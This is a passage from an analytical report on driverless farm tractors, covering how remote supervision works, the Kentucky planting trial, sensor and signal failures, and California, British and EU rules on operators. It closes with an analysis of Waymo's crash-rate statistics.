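OutRun has two versions. In the grain cart version, the driver of a combine harvester calls a driverless tractor and cart alongside, unloads grain into the cart and sends it away. PTx's *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025) describes a tractor that slows for an obstacle, stops if the obstacle doesn't clear and alerts the combine driver only when necessary. In the tillage version, the farmer can leave the field. According to AgWeb's *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm*, the tractor stops for an object and alerts the farmer, who can override the stop through the app.

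| System | Where the supervisor may be | Machines per person | If the data link or correction signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere tillage | Anywhere with a connection, but must visit after a stop for a person or vehicle | No published limit; one dealer's seven customers ran one each | A satellite link covers gaps in mobile coverage; response to a total loss unclear |
| PTx OutRun grain cart | In the combine, in the same field | One cart per combine in 2025; newer versions share carts | Can work without internet once it has the field map |
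| PTx OutRun tillage | Anywhere with a connection | No published limit | Satellite internet is the main link; response to a total loss unclear |
| Sabanto kit | Anywhere with a connection | Several tractors at once | The tractor pauses |

The number of machines per person is rising. According to Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022), Deere's system ran one autonomous tractor in a field at a time. PTx's *OutRun Retrofit Autonomy Kit* now lets any number of harvesters in a field, as well as truck drivers, call the nearest cart. This saves time at harvest, but the farm has to decide who is in charge if two people send the same cart different orders.

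The systems differ most in how they respond to losing the data link. According to Sabanto's *Auto Resume*, the tractor pauses if it loses its mobile connection or RTK correction. If the farmer has enabled automatic restarting and the fault clears within 15 seconds, the tractor resumes by itself. Otherwise it stays stopped and alerts the operator. Sabanto therefore tells people to wait 15 to 30 seconds before approaching a paused tractor, but a passing walker is unlikely to know this.

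Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous* reported, when PTx introduced OutRun, that its grain cart needs no internet connection once it has downloaded the field map. Continuing without a connection makes sense while the combine driver can see the cart. It is harder to justify when the only supervisor is miles away, because nobody could then stop the tractor remotely. Stopping in a field does little harm, so pausing when the connection drops seems the better default for unattended work.

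All three systems use tractors with ordinary cabs. A farmer can drive to the field, start the autonomous work and take the wheel again later, an option that passengers in a Zoox don't have.

### 2,000 acres in Kentucky

The most closely reported test on a working farm took place in New Haven, Kentucky, in 2026. Quint Pottinger sold two large tractors and two 40-foot planters, then fitted a Sabanto kit to a 135-horsepower John Deere tractor with a 20-foot planter. In April, Miller (2026) reported in *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* that Pottinger planned to plant 90 per cent of his 2,000 acres of corn and soybeans without a driver.

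By September, Morgan (2026) reported in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* that the farmer had planted his whole crop autonomously. No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* more cautiously calls him the first in Kentucky and puts him among fewer than 50 farms nationwide. A driver still harvested the crop.

Nobody has published a count of how often Pottinger had to intervene. At first he felt he had to check the planter every five minutes, but he checked less often as he came to trust the text alerts. Sabanto recommends a check every four hours, ideally combined with refilling fuel or seed. In April, Pottinger planned for a worker to refuel and inspect the machine in the morning. He would check it himself at noon, whoever was nearest would check it in the evening, and he would check it again from home at about 11 p.m.

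He planted 840 acres of corn in ten and a half days, according to KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*. Four checks a day would make about 42 checks, or one for every 20 acres. These are scheduled checks, not failures, and the total leaves out any unplanned stops.

When the tractor finished one farm in a block of three, it sent Pottinger pictures from its cameras and waited for him to confirm that it could cross to the next. It then waited for a second approval before planting. These pauses put a person in charge when the tractor was about to leave the area it had been working in, which seems a good use of remote supervision.

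Other work still needed someone in the cab. AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter* reports that the kit could not reverse, so people had to fill in the corners of fields. If someone stopped the tractor and drove it manually, they had to return it to the same spot before it could resume. Pottinger also expected three or four moves on public roads, where the tractor could not legally drive itself. When planting at 3.5 mph put the seed at the wrong depth, he changed gear and slowed the tractor to 2.8 mph.

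At Morgan's planning rate of 7 acres an hour, 840 acres takes 120 hours, or between 11 and 12 hours a day. He describes working from about 6 a.m. until midnight. Refills, turns, rain and unplanned stops could account for the difference, but the published figures don't show how much time each took.

RDO Equipment's results cover more farms but come from a company that sells the system. Seven customers worked 13,000 acres with Deere's autonomous tillage in 2025. Almost half of about 70 days that autumn had five or more hours of autonomous running, and a few had more than 12. On the shorter days, some farmers may have chosen to drive. Zima said the system ran far less reliably in 2024, when it stopped for many things it should have ignored. None of the three companies appears to publish the number of unplanned stops per 100 hours, the figure that would help a farmer most.

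### Dust, shadows and lost signals

Dust is a common problem for cameras. Zima said that Deere's tractor stops when dust covers about 70 per cent of the camera view and restarts by itself when the air clears. But if the wind blows from behind, the dust moves forward with the tractor, which can stop repeatedly. The farmer may have to change the direction of work or drive manually that day. PTx combines radar, which works well in dust, with lidar, a laser sensor that works well at night but less well in dust.

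The time lost to a false alarm depends on how long someone takes to clear it. Sabanto lists shadows, tree branches and weather among the causes of false alarms. Suppose a tractor stops by mistake every two hours during a 12-hour day. The farm loses 12 minutes if the supervisor clears each stop in two minutes by video, but three hours if each stop requires a half-hour trip. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce these stops but raise the chance of missing a person, so fast remote checking is the safer way to save time.

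Alerts also limit how many machines one person can supervise. AgWeb cites a study that estimated savings of $15 to $20 an acre if one worker manages four machines on a corn farm. At the same rate of false alarms, that worker would get two alerts an hour, which is manageable. But wind and dust could stop all four machines at once, much as the San Francisco power cut left many Waymos waiting at the same time.

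Remote checking needs a working connection, which many farms lack. In Britain, 17 per cent of farmers report a reliable mobile signal across their farm, according to a figure linked in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026). Pottinger added Starlink satellite internet because his planter monitor needed an uninterrupted connection and because he wanted a backup for the tractor.

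Satellite internet does not solve every positioning problem. In the *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2025), Sabanto's chief executive, Craig Rupp, named signal dropouts, tree cover and uneven ground as difficulties. Trees are a particular challenge for orchard machines such as the tractor in Kubota's pilot (Martin, 2026, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*). The correction service can also fail while everything on the tractor works. An early supplier's service became so unreliable that it caused steering problems and threatened Sabanto's launch, according to Trimble's *Sabanto's Autonomous Tractors Till New Ground for Agriculture*. Trimble, which later supplied Sabanto, can automatically switch the correction from the internet to a satellite when mobile coverage fails.

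Interference with the navigation signals themselves is harder to avoid, because a second data link cannot restore them. John Deere's *Mobile RTK* is accurate to 2.5 centimetres, at 95 per cent confidence over 15 minutes, when it has a clear view of the sky and there is no interference or solar disturbance. In May 2024, a strong solar storm disrupted precise guidance on many North American farms during corn planting.

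An older John Deere manual allows guidance to continue for up to three minutes after the correction signal degrades, in which time a tractor at 10 km/h travels 500 metres. That may be acceptable when a driver is watching the rows. When the cab is empty, the tractor's cameras can still detect a person even if its position is wrong, but they may not show that it has crossed a boundary that exists only on its map. Sabanto's rule of pausing as soon as RTK fails therefore makes sense, even if the farmer loses part of the night's planting.

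## Where a tractor may work without a driver

California's workplace safety rules prohibit a tractor from working a field with an empty cab while a crew works nearby. Britain has no such ban, but it holds the employer responsible for the safety of the work. In both places, if a public lane separates two fields, somebody usually has to get back into the cab to move the tractor between them.

### California's operator rule

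Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The first version dates from about 1960 and the present wording from 1977, according to *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), a memorandum from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was a response to field workers being killed or injured when tractors rolled over or drivers jumped off moving tractors.

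Narrow exceptions apply to machines that travel at 2 mph or less. People working on a seedling planter need only a control at their workstation that stops it immediately. If a furrow guides the machine, the operator may walk beside it, within 10 feet of the controls and with a good view of its path and of any workers nearby. Most adults walk faster than 2 mph, so the operator can catch up with the machine, which takes 3.4 seconds to travel 10 feet at that speed. Both exceptions rely on someone being able to physically reach the controls, which a farmer supervising by phone from miles away can't do.

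Cal/OSHA has authority only over places of employment. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner for Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that a field with no employees in it isn't one, which would put it outside the rule. The newspaper noted that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading. But the agency took a similar position in an August 2024 memo, allowing driverless vehicles if no workers are in the "zone of danger". It had given much the same answer earlier, when manufacturers first asked for a change, according to ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation*. Berg's memorandum, however, stated that any employer running a self-driving tractor without an operator at the controls was in violation unless it had a variance, which is official permission to depart from a rule.

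Some growers rely on the empty-field reading. GUSS makes driverless orchard sprayers, and one person in a pickup at the side of the field can watch up to eight of them on a laptop, Rice Farming reports. Growers already keep workers away during spraying because of the chemicals. At Bonterra, an organic wine estate in Mendocino County, six Thorvald robots from Saga Robotics move through 200 acres of vines after dark, using ultraviolet lamps to kill mildew. A person in the field controls them. That person and the one in the GUSS pickup are technically employees at work, so the exemption makes sense only if it depends on the area around the machine, not the whole field.

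The exemption is much less useful for crops that need crews on foot. Workers walk beside tractors and trailers to harvest lettuce, broccoli and corn, and to lay irrigation lines. These are the jobs in which a driverless tractor could run somebody over, and for which growers most want the rule changed.

### Two petitions refused

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) made the first attempt to change the rule in November 2018. It petitioned the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the rules that Cal/OSHA enforces, to allow operators off the machine if they followed the manufacturer's instructions. Manufacturers would then have decided how much supervision was enough. Cal/OSHA objected that there was very little safety data. The board's staff proposed an advisory committee, and a draft decision would have set one up, but in May 2019 the board refused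 the petition outright.

Monarch Tractor, a California company that made a 40-horsepower electric tractor, tried again in December 2021 with a far more specific proposal. A manufacturer would have to certify 500 hours or a year of operation with a person aboard and another 500 hours without one. Each entrance would need warning signs. The tractor would need stop buttons on both sides and the rear, and it would have to come to a full stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

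Monarch argued that the existing rule was ambiguous because software might count as the "operator". *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) assumed that an operator must be a person, but noted that the rule does not settle whether someone with a laptop or phone is "stationed at the vehicular controls". The board's staff again recommended a committee. Cal/OSHA thought the rule was clear and wanted to wait for the results of a trial that Monarch had already begun.

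The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board sided with Cal/OSHA, calling new rules "premature" and the existing one "not ambiguous". It voted 4 to 3 on 16 June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). Several members also objected that Monarch's trial had involved no farmworker unions or worker groups, as reported in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. Their objection was fair, because the workers on foot were the people at risk and could have reported near misses that the tractor's sensors did not record.

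### The Monarch trial

Cal/OSHA negotiated the trial for 19 months before granting Monarch a temporary experimental variance in August 2021. The trial covered three tractors at two vineyards, Wente in Livermore and Crocker & Starr in St Helena, and was due to last up to five years.

The first stage required a trained operator on the tractor for at least 500 hours and at least a year. In the second, which lasted another 500 hours, the cab could be empty. An operator on site had to check a video feed at least twice an hour and whenever the tractor detected an obstacle, and had to be able to stop the tractor remotely. The third stage kept the on-site operator and the video but dropped some of the detailed checks. Monarch could move to the next stage only if there had been no injuries, accidents or close calls.

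The conditions set out what the tractor had to do as a person came closer:

| Distance from the person | What the tractor had to do |
|---|---|
| 16 to 33 feet (5 to 10 m), in its path | Give a warning that people could see and hear |
| 7 to 16 feet (2 to 5 m), in any direction | Brake to slow down |
| 7 feet (2 m) | Already be stationary |

The tractor could travel at no more than 3.1 mph, or about 1.4 metres a second. With a one-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 1.7 metres to stop, which fits within the 3 metres between the second and third limits. But a person walking towards it at the same speed would cover 2 metres in that time and end up about 1.3 metres from the tractor, inside the third limit. The tractor therefore had to react in well under a second, which is realistic for software but not for the operator watching the video.

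The rules also required everyone entering the field to have training and wear a reflective vest. Nobody could nap there or wear headphones, except for work calls. After an emergency stop in the second stage, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it. That is stricter than Sabanto's remote restart, which requires only live video from the front camera.

These precautions should have made it fairly safe for the tractors to work around people. But when Cal/OSHA staff visited on 17 February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the field during testing. The agency complained that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to see whether the tractor could avoid workers.

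Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. That is about 69 detections an hour, although one person standing near the tractor could account for many of them. Cal/OSHA most needed to know how often the cameras missed someone, which a count of detections can't show.

The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation as for driverless taxis, 590 hours without an injury rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one injury every 197 hours. Monarch later put its total at more than 1,300 hours without an accident, which raises that figure to about 430. Many tractors work that many hours in a year, so the data could not exclude roughly one injury per tractor per year. A few tractors would never have run long enough to settle the question, but tests with dummies, some lying down or half hidden by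 vines, could have measured missed detections much sooner and without risk to anyone.

The board told its staff to follow the trial and wait for its conclusions, but they never got the evidence they wanted. In November 2025 Monarch filed layoff notices for 97 workers at its two Livermore addresses. The variance expired in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

### Five hundred pounds

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA officially dropped its opposition to driverless vehicles in agriculture, although it still did not allow them around workers. Its new chief, Debra Lee, told the board that officials had learned much from manufacturers, academics and demonstrations, but she urged caution. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*, she recommended that an advisory committee concentrate on machines that weigh less than 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and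 move no faster than 2 mph, because she thought they were unlikely to injure bystanders.

The physics supports her, because the energy of a moving machine is *mv*²/2, where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. At Lee's limits that is about 90 joules, roughly the energy of a 10-kilogram sack after falling 90 centimetres. A 9,000-pound tractor and spray rig at Monarch's 3.1 mph has more than 40 times as much. Weight and speed limits would not be enough on their own, because a light machine could still cause a serious injury with a blade or a spinning shaft.

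Almost nothing growers want to use would qualify. A Thorvald weighs about 900 pounds, nearly twice the limit but only about a tenth of the weight of a tractor and spray rig. Monarch's tractor had twice the permitted power, and Pottinger's has nearly seven times as much. Many ride-on lawn mowers would be too powerful. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* points out that farms in other states already use autonomous equipment that far exceeds these limits.

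Godwin thinks any new rule will have to distinguish light specialist robots from full-size driverless tractors. A sliding scale would do this better than a single cut-off. For example, a 900-pound robot moving at walking pace could work near people if it had a detection system and a stop button. A heavier tractor would also need an observer until it had its own safety record.

### Growers, manufacturers and unions

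In November 2024 the standards board set up the committee that its staff had proposed in 2019. The committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, worker groups, academics and regulators met three times, ending with a demonstration in Salinas in August 2025. It found almost no hard data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

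The staff then offered the board four options. The board could allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people. It could require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, much as California does for driverless cars. It could make Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses. Or it could leave the rule unchanged, and companies could still apply for variances.

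Growers and manufacturers argue that the rule endangers people by keeping them in the driver's seat. A Cal/OSHA engineer counted 14 tractor deaths from 2017 to 2022, nine of them from crushing, according to Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*. Taking drivers out of the cab would protect them from rollovers, pesticides and exhaust fumes, but it wouldn't protect people on foot from being run over. The argument therefore depends on how many of the 14 were driving, which the published figures don't include.

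Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the situation absurd, because similar machines already work without a rider in parks and beside roads. The comparison is a good one, although mowers in parks do not usually work beside a picking crew all day. Michael Miiller, of the California Association of Winegrape Growers, warned that Cal/OSHA could not cope with hundreds of applications from dozens of manufacturers. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, told the board that start-ups that raise 18 months of funding at a time would go out of business waiting a year for a permit.

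Tim Bucher, chief executive of the tractor-automation company Agtonomy, wants the board to count the software as the operator. He said of artificial intelligence, "That should be considered an operator," in Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025). This would satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, since the operator is there to stop the machine when something fails, including the software. Agtonomy has also applied for an experimental variance, which seems more useful.

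Unions want evidence first. Rob Carrion, who represents Operating Engineers Local Union No. 3 and sat on the committee, argued that records of incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. The Teamsters and the UFW Foundation, which is linked to the main farmworkers' union, also had seats. According to Miiller, the talks reached an impasse because the unions insisted on data from California farms, which nobody can collect under the existing law. The UFW Foundation did not reply when The Mendocino Voice asked about this.

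Miiller overstates the deadlock. A variance allows a company to collect this data legally, as Monarch's did, but Monarch's took 19 months to negotiate and no other company has ever had one. The unions are right that results from Kentucky cornfields are weak evidence about safety in vineyards full of people. The most promising solution is the staff's second option, a nearby observer during testing. Someone with a handheld switch can stop a tractor travelling at 10 km/h in about 4 metres, so this kind of supervision is far more practical in a field than on a freeway. The observer would get bored, as safety drivers do, so the trial would need short shifts and independent records of near misses.

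### What the board has done since

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *November 2025 Agenda* (2025) listed an update from the committee, but the board's chair, Joe Alioto, said at the time that the board would make no decision soon. Manufacturers were more hopeful, and AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) called the outcome a "reset". The California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) reports that by February 2026 farm groups were also lobbying the governor's office and legislative leaders for a solution.

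The Mendocino Voice checked every agenda of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board from January to August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. The board's *September 2026 Agenda* (2026) has none either. It covers oil refineries, first aid and 69 variances, all for lifts. In October the board held two public discussions on how it handles petitions and variances in general, which might eventually shorten the wait for companies such as Agtonomy.

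The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *2026 Meeting Schedule* lists no public hearings in October and no notices of proposed rules for November or December. The board must publish a proposal 45 days before a hearing, so the rule will almost certainly remain in force at the start of 2027.

### Other states and federal law

Federal workplace rules do not require an operator on a farm vehicle. They set general duties, such as guarding moving parts and training workers to use equipment safely, and do not mention driverless machines. Congress also bars the federal safety agency from spending money to enforce its rules on most farms with ten or fewer employees. In a state without its own inspectors, a family farm may therefore run a driverless tractor without an official ever checking how the farm supervises it.

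Little told the board that no other state has a rule like California's, and manufacturers act as if that is true. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) reports that John Deere introduced its large autonomous tractor in the Midwest, but in California it only tests the tractor.

Outside California, the manufacturer and the farmer largely decide how closely somebody watches the tractor. Deere requires a person to return to the field after the tractor stops for a person or vehicle, but that is company policy, and competitors don't have to follow it. This freedom let Pottinger plant 2,000 acres, but it also means that nobody has to report a near miss. California has too little experience with these tractors to write a good rule, and the states that have more aren't recording it in a form that would help. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison,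 recommended that machines record near misses automatically, as aircraft record flight data. Other states could ask for this without restricting anyone's planting.

### The hands-free hectare

The Hands Free Hectare project was an early British demonstration of driverless farming. In 2017 a team from Harper Adams University in Shropshire and the company Precision Decisions sowed, tended and harvested one hectare of spring barley without a driver on the machines or an agronomist walking the crop. They fitted a small tractor and an old combine harvester with control systems from hobby drones, and used drones and ground robots to collect samples and pictures.

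The hectare yielded about 4.5 tonnes of barley, somewhat below the national average. The drone software was not designed to hold a tractor on a straight line, so the machines left gaps between passes. The team improved the steering for the next crop, winter wheat. The barley was extremely expensive per tonne, but the aim was to prove that the whole season was possible.

The follow-up, the Hands Free Farm, began in 2019 and extended the work to several fields covering 35 hectares. This was harder because the machines had to deal with irregular boundaries and with each other. James Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues at Harper Adams used the experience to model an arable farm. They concluded that autonomous equipment could bring a medium-sized farm close to the lowest achievable cost per tonne and would make small, awkward fields cheaper to work.

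We can learn little from either project about safety around the public, because the machines were small, the staff knew them well, and somebody was ready to stop them. The trials are better evidence that a light tractor can do useful work, which matters for safety because a light machine does less harm when it hits something. A light tractor also takes longer to cover a field, but that matters little if no driver is waiting for it to finish.

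British growers have since moved to commercial machines. Some have tried the Robotti, a Danish implement carrier with no cab, on vegetables and other row crops. Saga Robotics runs its Thorvald robots on English strawberry farms and vineyards, where they treat mildew in much the same way as at Bonterra. No British rule sets a weight or speed limit for these machines.

### What British law asks of the farmer

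Britain has a general duty rather than a rule about operators. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect employees and anyone else the work affects, such as a walker on a footpath, as far as is "reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so a farmer who can't explain why a tractor was running unwatched is in a weak position.

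More specific regulations from 1998 cover work equipment. Remote-controlled, self-propelled equipment that could endanger people while moving must stop automatically once it leaves its control range. If it could crush or hit someone, it also needs protection against that. Whether a tractor that steers itself is "remote-controlled" is debatable, but it is sensible to assume that it is, at least when only a remote supervisor can stop it. Sabanto's system, which pauses when it loses its mobile connection, would fit the stopping requirement better than one that carries on.

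BS 8646:2023, a code of practice from the British Standards Institution, covers the use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. Unlike most standards in this field, it is written for the people who run the machines rather than those who build them. The code is voluntary, but it probably has more influence than that suggests, because after an accident an inspector or court could reasonably ask why a farm had ignored published advice.

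This approach suits a technology that changes every year. It lets a farmer use a 900-pound robot beside pickers if the precautions are good enough, which a grower in California can't do. But each farm has to judge for itself which precautions are good enough, often with only the manufacturer's word about how well the cameras detect people. Public footpaths make this harder. Monarch's trial relied on vests, training and a ban on headphones, none of which a farmer can impose on walkers crossing a field. The farm may have to stop the tractor near the path or put somebody there to watch.

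### International standards on supervision and boundaries

The international standard ISO 18497 is the closest thing manufacturers have to a common rulebook for these machines. Kernazitskas summarised the main principles of the 2018 edition. The machine needs one system to detect people and obstacles, and another to locate itself and keep it from leaving its working area by accident. It must check that the hazard zone is clear before each movement. If something enters that zone, the machine must give an alarm and go into a safe state, which for a tractor normally means stopping. A local or remote operator must be able to start and stop it, and the design must allow "adequate supervision".

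The 2018 edition did not specify how much supervision is adequate. It set no benchmarks, such as a response time for the supervisor or a maximum number of machines per person, which is one reason California's regulators did not simply adopt it.

The 2024 edition has four parts, covering general design, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and verifying that a machine meets the requirements. The part on operating zones matters because even a tractor that detects people perfectly is dangerous if it drives through a gap in the hedge and onto a lane. The part on verification is also relevant to the dispute in California, because a shared test would let a regulator compare machines before any of them had driven 100,000 hours.

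The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This is a device that lets a person who is not watching all the time receive information and alerts and give a few orders from a distance. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and may do so only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

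The machine must also either work in an enclosed area with guards or other protection round the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles. Few farmers will fence a wheat field to that standard, so most machines will need detection devices.

These requirements would rule out some current practices. Sabanto's remote restart, which ignores existing detections for a minute, does not appear to meet the requirements for working protective devices and a view of the working area. A machine also could not finish the field after losing all contact with its supervisor. A PTx grain cart, which can currently do so without internet, would need a local radio link to keep the supervisory function active.

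Separate EU legislation covers much of the design of ordinary tractors, so the new requirements apply most clearly to purpose-built field robots such as the Robotti. It is less certain how they will apply to a standard tractor with an added kit. The requirements don't bind American farms or, as a rule, British ones. But a manufacturer that sells in several countries will often prefer one design, so a farmer in Shropshire or Kentucky may well get a machine with the European supervisory function.

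### Getting to the next field

ISO 18497 does not cover public roads, and neither do most of the permissions described above. Monarch's tractors could use private farm roads and travel between rows of crops, but their variance barred them from using or crossing a public road. Pottinger's tractor in Kentucky needed a driver on public roads.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles regulates autonomous vehicles on public roads and does not regulate farm work on private land. According to the California State Assembly's hearing paper, the April 2026 rules opened the department's permits to vehicles above 10,001 pounds, which includes many tractors. But the permit requirements for testing, remote staff and emergency planning suit a company running a fleet of lorries. A farmer is unlikely to go through that process just to take a tractor across a road, and the manufacturer would have to prove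 that its system could handle traffic, junctions and cyclists as well as field hazards such as ditches.

British law leads to a similar result. A tractor on a public road needs a driver, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not yet change that, because its scheme for authorising self-driving vehicles is not in force. The Act's self-driving test does not obviously exclude tractors, so once the scheme starts, perhaps in late 2027, a manufacturer could in principle seek authorisation for one, with either a user-in-charge in the cab or a licensed operator overseeing the trip. A developer could already test a tractor on the road under the trialling code, but a farmer could not use that code for daily work.

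In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines a road to include any highway, and a public footpath is a highway. A driverless tractor that crosses a footpath in the middle of a field may therefore legally be using a road. The 2024 Act's new offence of using a vehicle with no driver and no licensed oversight could then apply to ordinary ploughing. Parliament was presumably thinking of cars, and ministers should settle whether the offence covers such farm work before it comes into force.

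| Place | Field with workers nearby | Field with no workers | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Operator at the controls, except for some machines at 2 mph or less, or under a variance | Allowed on Cal/OSHA's current reading | A person drives |
| Most other US states | No specific ban; general safety duties | No specific ban | A person drives |
| Great Britain | Allowed if the employer has made it safe, as far as reasonably practicable | Allowed, but the duty extends to walkers | A person drives, or a trial under the code |
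| European Union from January 2027 | Machine needs a supervisory function, plus detection or an enclosed area | The same | Separate road law; normally a person drives |

For now, farmers move a converted tractor by driving it from the cab, and a robot without a cab by trailer. Pottinger makes few road moves, so they are little trouble to him. A British farm with small, scattered fields would be worse off. If a machine covers 3 hectares an hour and the average field is 6 hectares, it finishes a field every two hours, and somebody must come out to move it each time it needs to cross a road. In the Harper Adams model, farms with small fields would gain most from driverless machines, but they may also need a driver most often.

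## Will people keep the power to override?

Road law still requires a farmer to return to the cab when a tractor has to move between fields. Most US states have no such rule for driverless taxis, so the future of override there depends on how much human operators cost, how well they do the job, and who takes the blame when a machine fails. Most of these factors discourage having a person at the controls, but several also give companies and governments reasons to keep the power to stop a vehicle or a whole fleet.

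### What a person costs per machine

If a worker costs $30 an hour, a car with its own driver costs $30 an hour in labour. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per remote worker, the labour cost falls to about 70 cents per car per hour. Doubling the ratio to 86 cars would save only another 35 cents.

Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If they all ran day and night, removing the drivers would save about $1.15 billion a year on these assumptions, while doubling the ratio would save about $14 million a year. The savings shrink in a similar way on a farm. A farmer who goes from supervising one tractor to four cuts the supervision cost per tractor by 75 per cent, but going from four to eight cuts only another 12.5 per cent of the original cost.

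Cost is a very strong argument against putting a driver in every vehicle, but a fairly weak one against keeping the last few remote workers. It still has some force there, because the $14 million appears in the budget every year and the benefit of spare staff is visible only during a power cut.

### Practice and spare staff compete

People lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge warned. Remote workers have one advantage over car owners because an employer can make them practise. Waymo told Senator Markey in its February letter that its remote workers train on playbacks of real events and must recertify every six months. Nobody retrains the owner of a car that steers itself, and a teenager who learns to drive in one may never build the skill.

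If better software cuts cars' requests for help to a tenth, each remote worker gets a tenth of the practice, unless the company cuts staff to match. Cutting staff would keep the remaining workers in practice but leave too few of them when many cars need help at once. A company could keep enough skilled workers by paying them to rehearse simulated emergencies. Airlines already do this with pilots, so skill loss seems a poor reason to expect remote override to disappear, though it is a much better reason to doubt that people in the driver's seat will be able to take over well.

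### Waymo's crash record

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, an override may replace a good decision with a bad one. The main evidence that driverless cars make fewer mistakes comes from Waymo, which said its cars had been in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer of these crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo. In an earlier update, at 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer, or 35 fewer, which also works out at about 3 crashes for its cars. The percentage apparently rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without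 adding to the count. Late police reports could still add to it, since Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the report.

With only three such crashes, the fleet's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, if the human benchmark is right.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

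Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so it weights each area by how much Waymo's cars drive there.

Waymo also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the count for human drivers. Federal researchers estimate that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo assumes that 100 took place for every 68 in the records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

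The comparison counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that also crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they have, but counting crashes per mile would make its crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached similar conclusions using a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Its cars were 91 per cent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle.

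Insurance claims offer a third check. Driverless cars may look safer partly because many people drive older cars, so one comparison used only the newest human-driven cars, which have features such as automatic braking. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

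| Source | Driverless miles | What it counts | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's letter to Markey | 127 million | Serious injury or death | 90% fewer |
| Waymo, earlier update | 170.7 million | Serious injury or death | 92% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |

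### What critics dispute

The record is weakest on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate in their data, only 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, and there would be none about a third of the time by luck alone. Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles. That is roughly the distance needed to detect a halving of the death rate. At the US average, a billion miles brings about 12 deaths. A fleet with half that rate would have about six, while a fleet with the average rate would have six or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time.

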